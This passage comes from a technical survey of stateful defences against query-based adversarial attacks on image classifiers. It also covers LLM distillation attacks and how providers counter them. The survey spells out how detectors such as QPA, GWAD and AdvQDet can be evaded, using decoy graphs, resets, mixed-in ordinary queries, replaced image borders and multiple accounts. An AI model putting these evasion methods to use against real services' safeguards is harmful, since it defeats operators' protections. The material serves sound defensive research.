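The designers tested six attacks on four image collections, with 100 pictures for each combination. For the detection tests, they mixed the attack queries into ordinary ones so that attacks made up 1% of the traffic. The table gives averages over the attacks and collections, without handwritten digits for PIHA, which needs colour:

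| Measure | Blacklight | PIHA | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack queries detected, ordinary attacks | 71% | 77% | 96% |
| Queries before the first detection | 5.1 | 5.0 | 20.2 |
| False positives, image collections | 0.07% | 0.17% | 0.04% |
| False positives, video frames | 31.7% | 23.7% | 0.23% |
| Success rate of OARS attacks | 78% | 88% | 4% |

Blacklight's false-positive rate of 0.07% excludes one result of 13% on handwritten digits. QPA's rate is only slightly lower than Blacklight's on varied pictures, but much lower on video. QPA's designers tested frames from 100 randomly chosen videos of people's faces, and repeated the test ten times. They credit QPA's feature extractor, which smooths out pixel noise, but PIHA uses the same extractor and flagged nearly a quarter of the frames, so the improvement must come mostly from QPA's graphs and neural network. Footage of an empty corridor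 would be a harder test than these videos of moving people, because its frames would form one large, very dense graph.

QPA also checks queries between 3.4 and 11 times faster than Blacklight, depending on the dataset. Checking a query took 1.9 milliseconds on CIFAR-10 and 14.5 on ImageNet. To save time, QPA keeps only the 20 highest-scoring graphs in memory and moves the rest to disk. When the designers mixed the first 200 queries of four different attacks into the same traffic, QPA still detected 94% of the attack queries if the attacks had different target images and 97% if they shared one.

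OARS fails because once QPA has flagged a graph, it rejects every new query that links to that graph, including queries far enough apart to get past PIHA. In one NES attack on ImageNet, the attacker gave up after 614 queries because no spacing worked, although no two queries were close enough to count as a collision by themselves.

QPA's designers ran OARS with its default settings and did not adapt it to QPA. An attacker who knows QPA's design could exploit at least three weaknesses. One is that QPA doesn't judge the first 15 queries on a picture, because their graph is too small. This already helped OARS on CIFAR-10, where Square Attack succeeded 20% of the time and QEBA 18%. The designers attribute these successes to pictures for which the attack needed no more than ten queries. Very short attacks such as DPAttack make this weakness more serious.

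An attacker can also wait, since QPA empties its store every 24 hours. The designers estimate that an attack would take 333 days, dividing the average attack length of 6,721 queries by the 20.2 queries an attacker can send each day. But SurFree, a short attack, needed only 167 queries on CIFAR-10, and QPA took 45 to detect it, so by the same calculation it would take four days.

The third weakness is in Grubbs's test. Several equally high scores inflate the standard deviation and can keep one another from being flagged. If QPA compares 20 graphs and three have the same high score while the rest score zero, $G_{test}$ is 2.3, below the critical value of 2.9, and QPA flags none of them. With 1,000 graphs, just over 50 would need to share the high score to go unflagged. An attacker could easily build decoy graphs by sending near-copies of unrelated pictures, and could grow them all to 15 nodes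 before QPA evaluated any of them. The designers tested QPA against four simultaneous attacks but did not include decoys.

Ali and colleagues tested a simpler attack on QPA, running an unmodified Square Attack on ImageNet. When the perturbation budget limited the straight-line distance from the original image, as in most of the tests by QPA's designers, the attack succeeded 1% of the time. When the budget instead limited the change to any single colour value to 0.05, it succeeded 32.5% of the time, even though QPA rejected 98% of the queries. In a run of 700 queries, that leaves about 13 answers, roughly the number QPA provides before it can judge a graph.

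### Watching how queries change

Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, ignore the distance between queries and look at the direction of each change. Their detector, GWAD, takes three successive queries and computes the cosine of the angle between the two changes:

$$\delta_i=x_i-x_{i-1},\qquad DS=\frac{\delta_{i-1}\cdot\delta_i}{\|\delta_{i-1}\|\,\|\delta_i\|}.$$

In HopSkipJump's gradient estimate, the three queries are $x+\epsilon u_1$, $x+\epsilon u_2$ and $x+\epsilon u_3$, where the $u_i$ are independent random directions. In thousands of dimensions, such directions are almost exactly perpendicular and equally long. The changes are $\epsilon(u_2-u_1)$ and $\epsilon(u_3-u_2)$, so

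$$DS\approx\frac{-\|u_2\|^2}{\sqrt2\,\|u_2\|\cdot\sqrt2\,\|u_2\|}=-\frac12.$$

For the mirrored pairs in NES, the result is $-1/\sqrt2$, or about $-0.71$. The noise size, $\epsilon$, cancels out, so increasing the noise, as an OARS attacker does to get past Blacklight, makes no difference to GWAD.

Unrelated pictures also give about $-0.5$ on average, but an attack can be detected by how little its values vary. The standard deviation is 0.39 for ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures and only about 0.014 for independent Gaussian noise in 3,072 dimensions. GWAD collects the last 256 values in a histogram and passes it to a small neural network, which Park and colleagues trained on histograms from six attacks. For the ordinary class, they used random numbers from normal distributions instead of real pictures.

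GWAD detected each of the six attacks at least 99.4% of the time when tested at randomly chosen points in long attack sequences. It also detected QEBA and SurFree, which were not in its training data. On CIFAR-10, the OARS versions of NES, HopSkipJump and QEBA had a 0% success rate against GWAD, and the OARS version of Square had a 5% success rate. Park and colleagues ran the OARS attacks using the original code with its settings for Blacklight.

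GWAD's designers took their ordinary queries from more realistic sources than most designers do. GWAD flagged no street scenes filmed from a moving car. It flagged 1.3% of infrared pictures taken from the air, compared with 16.9% for Blacklight. But it flagged 18% of heads cut from successive film frames, not much better than Blacklight's 25%. A fixed camera could cause even more false alarms. If nothing moves and the sensor's noise is independent from frame to frame, three frames have the same geometry as three HopSkipJump queries, and the cosine is again almost exactly $-0.5$.

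Park and colleagues also designed attacks specifically for GWAD. Randomly varying the size of the noise did not help. Shifting the noise's average helped only when the shift was large enough to damage the attack. Mixing ordinary pictures into the queries worked much better. GWAD caught every attack with up to 1.5 ordinary pictures per attack query, about 80% with two, and practically none with ten. At $1.50 per thousand queries, adding ten ordinary pictures for each attack query would raise the cost of a 1,000-query attack from $1.50 to $16.50.

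On a shared service, other customers' queries arrive between the attacker's, so the attacker may not need to send extra queries to separate them. If the detector kept a separate sequence for each account, an attacker could again avoid detection by spreading queries across many accounts.

GWAD+, the designers' remedy, passes a query on to GWAD only if it resembles a recent one. It shrinks each picture to 32 by 32 pixels, reduces it to an outline of its edges, and compares the outline with those of the last 100 queries. This restored detection to over 99% when ten ordinary pictures were sent per attack query. But the screen is itself a similarity test with a threshold, and Park and colleagues did not test an attacker who tries to get past it. The screen also covers only a short period, since a single customer at Google's rate limit would replace even a store of 1,000 queries, the largest they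 tried, within 34 seconds.

GWAD failed even against an ordinary Square Attack. In Ali and colleagues' test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time with a perturbation budget of 0.05, and GWAD flagged fewer than 1% of the queries. Many of the altered pictures exceeded Park and colleagues' limit on Euclidean distance. With a budget of 0.01, however, the attack still succeeded on 63.8% of pictures, nearly all of them within that limit. Ali and colleagues filled GWAD's history before each attack, which favoured the detector.

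Square Attack probably escapes detection because it recolours a whole patch uniformly. Each change then depends on a handful of random choices instead of thousands, so the cosines vary in much the same way as they do for ordinary pictures. GWAD detected the attack better when the attack recoloured several squares at once. The OARS version of Square also does this, which helped it against Blacklight but seems to have made it easier for GWAD to recognise. That may explain why it succeeded only 5% of the time in the designers' test.

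### An encoder trained on adversarial pictures

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *AdvQDet*, kept the comparison of single queries but replaced the feature extractor. They started from the image encoder of CLIP, a large model that OpenAI trained on pictures and their captions. Their method, contrastive prompt tuning, adds 20 trainable vectors, called prompt tokens, to the encoder's input and adjusts them so that altered versions of one picture get similar features. For two versions $i$ and $j$, the loss is

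$$\ell=-\log\frac{\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}{\sum_k\exp(s_{ik}/\tau)},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of their features, $k$ runs over the pictures in the training batch, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the closest ones count. The loss falls as $i$ moves closer to $j$ than to the other pictures. Half of the training uses ordinary edits such as cropping. For the other half, Wang and colleagues also perturb the edited pictures with a white-box attack, so that the encoder learns to resist deliberate changes.

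AdvQDet compares each query with all past queries from all accounts and flags it if the cosine similarity exceeds 0.95 for small images or 0.9 for large ones. In the designers' tests, seven standard attacks on five image datasets never succeeded, and AdvQDet flagged 99% of the attempts within five queries. OARS versions of six attacks also never succeeded on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. The tests used 1,000 images each from CIFAR-10 and a German traffic-sign dataset, and 100 from each of the other three. With 100 images, zero successes are compatible with a true success rate of up to 3%.

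Wang and colleagues also gave attackers access to the encoder. In the strongest version, the attacker knew every detail of the detector and followed each query step with ten steps of a white-box attack on the encoder. The similarity scores fell slightly, but AdvQDet still flagged a query within the first five. Wang and colleagues don't report how many queries were answered after that or how often the attacks succeeded, only that the attacks took about 100 times as many queries to converge.

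The search is practical at a moderate scale. Comparing a query with a million stored ones took 2.6 milliseconds on a graphics card. The designers' storage example has a million users sending 100 queries each, and searching those 100 million entries the same way would take about a quarter of a second, unless the service used one of the faster approximate methods that Wang and colleagues suggest.

When AdvQDet flags a query for matching a stored picture, the service can return the answer it saved for that picture. This hides the detection well with hard labels but not with soft labels. Two different pictures almost never get exactly the same probabilities, so an attacker who sees the same probabilities twice knows that the second query was flagged.

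Wang and colleagues defined a false-positive rate but did not measure it, so they did not find out how often customers would get a saved answer for the wrong class. Ali and colleagues measured how often a traffic sign matched a sign of a different class. At the designers' threshold for these pictures, this happened with 32% of the signs for a speed limit of 30 and 73% of those for 80, but 0.5% of stop signs. The customer would get the wrong speed limit unless the store also held a closer picture of the right sign. The similarity measure that protects against small perturbations also makes signs with different numbers look alike.

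### Replacing half of the picture

Ali and colleagues write that QPA, GWAD and AdvQDet were all claimed to limit OARS to 0% success, but only AdvQDet's designers reported zero in every test. AdvQDet was also the only one of the three that largely withstood a standard Square Attack. The attack succeeded on nine of 200 ImageNet pictures (4.5%), and the classifier got all nine wrong on the first query.

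DazzlePatch, the attack with replaced borders described earlier, targets AdvQDet. The attacker keeps a central square of 160 or 170 pixels out of 224 and takes the rest from a different photograph for every query, so 42% to 49% of the picture is new each time. The borders must contain recognisable objects for the attack to work well. With random noise as the border, AdvQDet flagged 99.6% of the queries and the attack succeeded only 5% of the time, because the encoder largely ignored the noise. The experiments used 993 photographs of snowmobiles and snowploughs, which probably look more alike than randomly chosen photographs would.

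The attacker continues after the first wrong answer until the classifier is more confident in the wrong class, so that the picture stays misclassified once the original borders are restored. In one run, this extra phase raised the success rate from 13.5% to 21%. Against AdvQDet, the attacker also tested each change with three different borders and combined the results, so that the change would depend less on any one border.

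The table compares DazzlePatch with a Square Attack that recolours 150 or 170 squares at once, both on 200 ImageNet pictures. In repeated runs, the attacker tried again with new random choices on the pictures where earlier runs had failed. For the last column, Ali and colleagues raised the budget in steps to 0.09.

| Detector | Attack | First run, budget 0.05 | Repeated runs, budget 0.05 | All runs, budget up to 0.09 | Queries flagged in first run |
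|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QPA | Square | 59.5% | 67.5% (5 runs) | 96% (15 runs) | 17% |
| QPA | DazzlePatch | 34.5% | 54.5% (5 runs) | 87.5% (15 runs) | 3% |
| AdvQDet | Square | 14% | 24.5% (10 runs) | 49% (22 runs) | 99.7% |
| AdvQDet | DazzlePatch | 21% | 39% (10 runs) | 75.5% (22 runs) | 41% |
| AdvQDet with random cropping | DazzlePatch | 11% | 21.5% (10 runs) | 49% (22 runs) | 56% |

Against QPA, DazzlePatch avoided detection better than the Square Attack but succeeded less often, so an attacker who doesn't mind rejections has no reason to prefer it.

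The Square Attack on AdvQDet is a useful baseline. AdvQDet flagged 99.7% of its queries, so the attacker got only about two answers per run of 700 queries. After 22 runs, the attack had still fooled the classifier on 49% of the images. A detector that needs two similar queries can do little about this, because the attacker was mostly guessing and the classifier was easy to fool at the larger budgets. The fairest measure of what DazzlePatch adds is the gap between the two attacks' success rates at a budget of 0.05, which is 14.5 percentage points after ten runs. The gap after a single run is small enough to be due to chance.

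Repeated runs also assume that the service empties its store between them. At one reset a day, ten runs would take ten days.

Random cropping made AdvQDet more resistant. A random crop often removes part of the borrowed border, so the repeated centre makes up more of the image that the detector compares. An attacker could regain some success by using more queries. In one run, the success rate was 17% instead of 11% when the attack used a limit of 5,000 queries rather than 700, a smaller central patch and 20 borders for each change.

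### When attacker and defender both learn

In each of these tests, the detector's settings were fixed before the attack began. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues let both sides adjust, in what they call an "Adversarial Markov Game", where attacker and defender take turns. The attacker doesn't know whether there is a detector, and the defender doesn't know which queries belong to an attack. Each side uses reinforcement learning to adjust while the other's behaviour stays fixed.

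The attacker controls the settings of a hard-label attack. For HopSkipJump, these are the noise size, the number of queries per gradient estimate and the step length. The second attack, a version of the Boundary Attack that favours smooth noise patterns, has four settings. If adjusting these doesn't defeat the defence, the attacker also learns how often and how strongly to transform the pictures. The attacker earns reward mainly by getting closer to the original picture while keeping the target class.

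An encoder trained with a contrastive loss turns each query into a point, and the defence draws a sphere around the last query that it judged to be an attack. The defender controls only the sphere's radius. A new query inside the sphere counts as part of the attack, and the sphere moves to it. The service then returns the second most likely class instead of rejecting the query. The defender gains reward for catching attack queries and loses it for catching ordinary ones. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the ordinary queries so that noise alone doesn't identify an attack.

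They report that their learned attacks, which got past Blacklight without using its rejections, outperformed OARS. They also report that their own defence fully withstood OARS, but this is weak evidence because OARS depends on rejections and the defended service never openly rejects a query.

An attacker can still find out which queries the defence flagged. The earlier test, which uses near-copies of a picture the classifier clearly gets right, works even better against this defence than against random labels, because the second most likely class is always wrong for such a picture. The false answers hinder the attacker more during the attack itself. Near the decision boundary, the two most likely classes are usually the original and the target, and swapping them reverses the answer on which the gradient estimate depends.

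The theory behind the game is weaker than it seems. One proposition shows that an attacker can improve at evasion by gradient ascent, but the attacker's reward counts the queries that weren't flagged, and this defence is designed to conceal which those are. A corollary states that the defender's learning reaches the best possible policy, but gradient ascent on a smooth function generally finds only a point where small changes no longer help. Even a best response would be best only against the attacker it was trained on, who could then start learning again.

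### How the tests compare

The designers' tests with OARS and the later attacks gave such different results largely because they asked different things of the attacker:

| Test | Was the attack redesigned for this detector? | What the attacker knew | Ordinary queries | Does the action reveal the verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QPA, by its designers; 100 images per attack and collection | No, OARS with default settings | Answers and rejections | Same image collections; 100 face videos | Yes, rejection |
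| GWAD, by Park and colleagues; number of images for OARS not stated | OARS no; mixed-in pictures and altered noise yes | How GWAD works | Image collections, street scenes, aerial pictures, film frames | No action specified |
| AdvQDet, by Wang and colleagues; 100 or 1,000 images per attack and collection | OARS no; attacks on the encoder yes | Up to the complete detector | None measured | With soft labels, through repeated probabilities |
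| Adversarial Markov Games, by Tsingenopoulos and colleagues | Yes, by learning against the defence | Hard labels only | Pictures with added noise | Not openly, but a test picture shows it |
| GWAD, by Ali and colleagues; 1,000 images | No, ordinary Square Attack | Class probabilities | None measured | Not needed for the attack |
| QPA and AdvQDet, by Ali and colleagues; 200 images | Yes, DazzlePatch and many squares | Class probabilities and which queries were flagged | Traffic signs, for AdvQDet | Yes, and the attacker uses it |

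An ordinary attack defeated GWAD, so an attacker doesn't always need to redesign an attack and can sometimes succeed with one that the detector's designers didn't test. Park and colleagues tested an OARS version of Square but not the simpler original, and QPA's designers tested Square only with a limit on straight-line distance. Designers should therefore run every standard attack under both kinds of limit before turning to adaptive ones.

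How an attacker uses knowledge of the detector matters more than having it. Wang and colleagues gave the attacker the complete encoder, but the attacker used it only to adjust small perturbations, which the encoder had learned to resist. DazzlePatch doesn't need the encoder's weights and uses a change that the encoder's training didn't cover. The attacker can make that change as large as necessary because the perturbation budget applies only to the final image.

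The success rates for DazzlePatch all come from attacks on a classifier that returned probabilities, and the attacker updated the attack only after queries that the detector had missed. Ali and colleagues suggest that a hard-label attack could also work on the central patch, but they left that test to future work. A hard-label attack would be harder against AdvQDet in particular, because a saved label looks like a real one and the attacker would often not know which answers to ignore.

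## What is known about deployed services

Researchers tested SD, Blacklight and the later detectors on their own classifiers, using public image collections in place of customers' queries. Evidence from live services comes mainly from companies that sell access to language models and have caught competitors copying the models. It includes a good deal about how attackers get accounts but very little about similarity measures.

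### Whether providers compare queries

The closest thing to a provider's statement that it compares queries is *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) by Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models. A distillation attack is a form of model extraction in which a company trains its own model on the answers of another company's model without permission. Anthropic lists classifiers and "behavioral fingerprinting" systems that look for such attacks in its traffic, and tools that look for coordinated activity across many accounts. One telltale sign is a prompt that arrives in tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts.

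A provider can only notice that by relating queries to one another, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it measures the distance between each query and the stored ones, as Blacklight does, or counts something simpler. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) is no more specific about how Google's systems recognised, in real time, a campaign of over 100,000 prompts aimed at the reasoning of its Gemini models. Neither account is evidence that a service runs SD, Blacklight or a similar research defence, and MindSpore's detector shows only that a developer could install one.

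Detecting distillation also differs from detecting a search for an adversarial example. The smallest of the three distillation campaigns that Anthropic describes had over 150,000 exchanges, while SurFree needed about 149 queries to get past Blacklight on CIFAR-10. A provider could therefore detect a campaign of that size from its volume alone and still miss a search as short as SurFree's.

### How attackers get accounts

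The incident reports are more useful for judging the price of an account, which SD's designers assumed to be substantial and Feng and colleagues assumed to be minimal. Anthropic attributes over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 670 per account, to three Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax). A single reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, and new accounts replaced those Anthropic banned. The 97 bans in SD's original tests would have removed about half a percent of that network's accounts.

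These figures don't include a price, and the buyers were companies with large budgets. But resellers make the price less important, because a customer can buy access without opening an account. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes a letter in which OpenAI told a US House committee about networks of unauthorised resellers. The NSA, CISA and FBI add in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), that the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers.

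SD's designers said that requiring a working phone number or credit card, for example, makes an account costly. According to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a secondhand summary, some distillers used stolen credit cards and access keys. Feng and colleagues' assumption therefore looks closer to the truth for organised attackers, but it may not hold for someone working alone or for a service that checks each customer's identity carefully.

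Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports better results from later in the year. Early evidence suggests that new methods cut the amount of reasoning data that distillers harvested from Claude by around 90% to 99%. Reasoning here means the text that the model produces before its answer. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* lists three kinds of measures: controls on moving reasoning data between accounts, a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract it, and penalties for persistent abusers, including bans, usage caps and charges for blocked queries.

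The total doesn't show how much the bans contributed. Anthropic had already been banning accounts, and the distillers had replaced them, so the other measures probably made much of the difference. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* notes that the figures come from internal evaluations and that Anthropic doesn't know how long the protection will last. For an image classifier, the nearest equivalent to withholding the reasoning is returning only hard labels, which slows most attacks however many accounts the attacker has.

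### The cost of breaking the rules

Many services use a classifier to find forbidden content, such as nudity or malware, and penalise accounts that submit it. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that the total number of queries is a poor measure of what an attack on such a service costs. They count separately the queries that the classifier puts in a forbidden class. They call these queries flagged, but similarity plays no part in it, so "violations" is a clearer name. The attacker's cost is

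$$\text{cost}=c_0\,Q_{total}+c_v\,Q_v,$$

where $Q_{total}$ is the number of queries, $Q_v$ the number of violations, $c_0$ the basic cost of any query and $c_v$ the extra cost of a violation.

Debenedetti and colleagues used platforms' published rules to estimate how much worse a violation is for an attacker than an ordinary query. Facebook stopped an account from posting for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, but let users put 1,000 photographs in one album. From these and similar rules at Twitter, they estimate that a violation is 1,000 to 10,000 times worse.

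They then ran five hard-label attacks on an ImageNet classifier, treating the picture's original class as the forbidden one. Three of the attacks are new here. OPT measures the distance to the decision boundary in many random directions, Sign-OPT checks only whether that distance has shrunk, and RayS adds or subtracts the same amount at every pixel value and flips the signs in one rectangle at a time. The last column assumes that the attacker abandons an account after seven violations:

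| Attack | Perturbation limit | Total queries | Violations | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | straight-line distance | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) | 711 |
| Boundary | straight-line distance | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) | 549 |
| Sign-OPT | straight-line distance | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) | 219 |
| HopSkipJump | straight-line distance | 1,752 | 953 (54%) | 137 |
| HopSkipJump | largest change | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) | 256 |
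| RayS | largest change | 328 | 244 (74%) | 35 |

An attacker who waits out the one-day restrictions would need fewer accounts. Even so, simply counting violations can be a stricter defence than SD. HopSkipJump with a limit on straight-line distance reaches seven violations after about 13 queries, while SD needs about 51 queries to ban an account.

This can also raise the cost of getting past Blacklight. The $2.36 calculated earlier for HopSkipJump on CIFAR-10 covers only the price of 1,573 queries. If 54% of them were violations, the attacker would also use up about 120 accounts. This applies only when the attacker starts from something forbidden. A service that names plants or animals has no forbidden class, so its customers can't commit violations.

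#### Fewer violations, more queries

An attacker can reduce violations by searching for the boundary differently. A binary search finds the boundary to within a thousandth of the line in about ten queries, about half of which land on the forbidden side and count as violations. If the attacker instead starts at the harmless end and moves towards the original picture in 1,000 small steps, only the query that crosses the boundary is a violation, but the search can take 1,000 queries. A compromise is to take about 32 large steps, go back one, and take up to 32 small ones, which results in two violations.

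Debenedetti and colleagues compare this to finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall while breaking as few eggs as possible. They built the method into several attacks, with very different results. The figures for the modified attacks follow from the ratios that they report for ImageNet:

| Attack | Violations | Other queries |
|---|---|---|
| RayS, original | 244 | 84 |
| RayS, modified | 103 | 287 |
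| HopSkipJump, original | 953 | 799 |
| HopSkipJump, modified | 611 | 1.13 million |

The modified RayS is clearly better for the attacker at any plausible cost of a violation. The modified HopSkipJump is worth using only if a violation costs more than about 3,300 times as much as an ordinary query. The estimated range includes ratios that high, but the true ratio may be lower. At Google's price, the extra queries would cost about $1,700 and save 49 accounts, so an attacker would choose this version only if accounts cost more than about $35 each.

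A later paper, *Rewriting the Budget* (2025), weights queries by which side of the decision boundary they fall on, and minimizes the weighted total instead of the number of violations. Its attacks use a more cautious form of binary search, and estimate gradients from noise that lands more often on the side with the lower weight.

An attacker who tries to avoid violations can find it harder to avoid collisions. If a RayS attacker moves towards the boundary in steps of 0.001 of the pixel range, neighbouring queries on ImageNet share about 39 of Blacklight's 50 hashes by the approximate formula, well above the limit of 25. Debenedetti and colleagues did not consider stateful defences, so their results don't show how difficult an attack would be on a service that both counted violations and compared queries.

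#### A test on a commercial service

Debenedetti and colleagues also attacked a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 ImageNet pictures that another classifier had labelled as unsafe. Earlier tests on commercial services had used only three to five pictures. The original RayS attack needed 225 queries, 172 of which were violations, while the modified version needed 311 queries, 79 of which were violations. At seven violations per account, the original attack would need 25 accounts and the modified version 12.

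The account figures are calculations. The service sells its classifier to customers who are expected to send such images, so it had no reason to punish them. The attacks also changed the pictures more than usual, by up to 32 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, which is two and a half times the common budget of 0.05 on a 0-to-1 scale. The changes were noticeable, but the pictures still showed the same content.

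The researchers think the service was harder to fool because it accepted only whole pixel values. This restriction would hinder other attacks too. For example, the usual NES noise is a quarter of the step between whole pixel values, so rounding would leave about 95% of the values unchanged.

This service probably wasn't rejecting near-copies of earlier queries in 2023. Debenedetti and colleagues sent it hundreds of RayS queries for each picture and report no interference, even though consecutive RayS queries often differ mainly in one rectangle.

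### How a shared store reveals other customers' queries

Because all accounts share Blacklight's store, anyone who has a copy of a picture can submit it to find out whether another customer sent it recently. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) tested this on CIFAR-10 in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*. They sent 1,000 images to a classifier behind Blacklight to represent customers' queries, then submitted the same images again along with 1,000 that nobody had sent. Blacklight rejected all the repeated images and none of the new ones, so the attacker correctly identified which of the 2,000 had been sent before.

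The first result was guaranteed because identical pictures have identical fingerprints. The second would be a little worse on a busy service with a fuller store. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that someone has already sent a certain picture. If Blacklight wrongly rejects 0.2% of ordinary pictures, as it did with a million in the store, a rejection should raise the attacker's estimate to about 83%.

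The attacker needs the picture, or something very close to it, and learns only that somebody sent it, but that can be enough to identify a person. For example, an employer who gave one worker a confidential diagram could find out whether it had reached an outside image service. The attacker gets only one try before the next reset, because the test picture is also stored. A customer who sends the same picture later the same day is then rejected. Someone who knew which pictures a competitor was about to submit could block them all by submitting them first.

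Blacklight's secret salts don't prevent this or other probing, and the attacker may not need to know much about the filter. Debenedetti and colleagues also studied GitHub Copilot, a commercial programming assistant that filters out output resembling its training data. Without knowing how the filter worked, they inferred from its behaviour that the training data ended around October 2021. Copilot's filter compares outputs with training data, not customers' queries with one another, but the leak has the same cause.

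As a possible repair, Debenedetti and colleagues suggest rejecting a query only when the number of similar past queries reaches a random threshold, but they didn't test this. Suppose the service picks a secret number from 1 to 10 for each group of similar pictures. An attacker who keeps submitting a picture no one else has sent gets 1 to 10 answers before the first rejection. If one other customer has already sent it, the attacker gets 0 to 9. The attacker can be certain whether the other customer sent it only after getting 0 or 10 answers, which happens one time in ten.

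However, the repair would weaken the defence. Someone searching for an adversarial example would get an average of 5.5 answers, instead of one, from near-copies of a picture. This would hardly help NES, but it would help an attack that uses very few queries, such as DPAttack.

Returning a saved answer, as AdvQDet proposes, would hide more. If the service gives only hard labels, a customer who submits a stored picture gets the same label as anyone else and learns nothing unless the answer arrives noticeably faster.

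### Choices for a service in use

Debenedetti and colleagues present the choice between a shared store of queries and separate stores for each account as a direct conflict between security and privacy. A service could reduce the conflict by pooling queries only from accounts it has other reasons to connect, such as the shared payment methods and coordinated timing that Anthropic used to link accounts. The detector would then never compare unrelated customers' pictures, which would prevent the privacy leak and many accidental matches. But it would miss attacks spread across accounts with no visible connection, and a reseller's accounts may also carry innocent customers' requests.

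Besides affecting attackers and false alarms, a longer retention time lets a curious outsider check a longer period for a particular picture. If the service empties its store daily, a rejection means that someone sent the picture that day, while a 30-day store extends this to the whole month. A short retention time also weakens privacy, because the outsider can repeat the test after every reset and learn on which days the picture came in.

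Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* reports that the three distillation campaigns lasted from weeks to months. By October, according to Clubic, Anthropic was banning some accounts less than two hours after a campaign began. That is fast enough to stop most of a campaign that needs millions of answers, but too slow to stop an OARS attack, which can finish in less than a minute.

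A service that wants to stop an attacker's search has to act on individual queries, which leaks information about its similarity measure. A platform that publishes pictures can also check the account's recent uploads before publication, or take the picture down afterwards, because the attacker gains nothing until the finished picture appears.

**Human review.** Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes investigators who examine suspicious activity before the company bans the accounts involved. People can't review every collision on a service that produces thousands of false alarms a day, so the collisions need to be filtered first. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a two-stage system for blocking harmful conversations that would also suit this task. A classifier that takes little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate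 classifier. The first classifier can tolerate more false alarms because it doesn't refuse the exchanges it flags. A stateful defence could likewise follow a collision with a closer check, such as QPA's analysis of linked queries, and send investigators only the cases that might lead to a ban.

The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* gives the false-positive rate of Anthropic's new system as less than 0.1%, so it could still make nearly 1,000 mistakes per million legitimate requests. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API safety filters*, a help page for an earlier model, tells customers to contact support if they think a filter has wrongly blocked a request.

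Support staff have to be careful when the store is shared, because telling a customer that a picture matched someone else's would confirm what an outsider might want to know. Staff can safely release the answer or exempt that picture without giving the reason.

Charging for blocked requests makes mistaken blocks more annoying for customers, who pay and get nothing. It would also do little against an attacker who has learned to avoid collisions. In the NES attack with OARS described earlier, Blacklight rejected about 80 of 3,075 queries, so charging for the rejections would have raised the bill by less than 3%.

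The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory recommends subtly altering the answers to suspected distillers, and Google Threat Intelligence Group mentions defences that can make a copied model worse. This makes sense against distillation because the copier needs many good answers, although the agencies warn that the companies doing the copying check for such countermeasures. A customer whom the service wrongly suspects would probably not check, and so would not know that there was anything to appeal.
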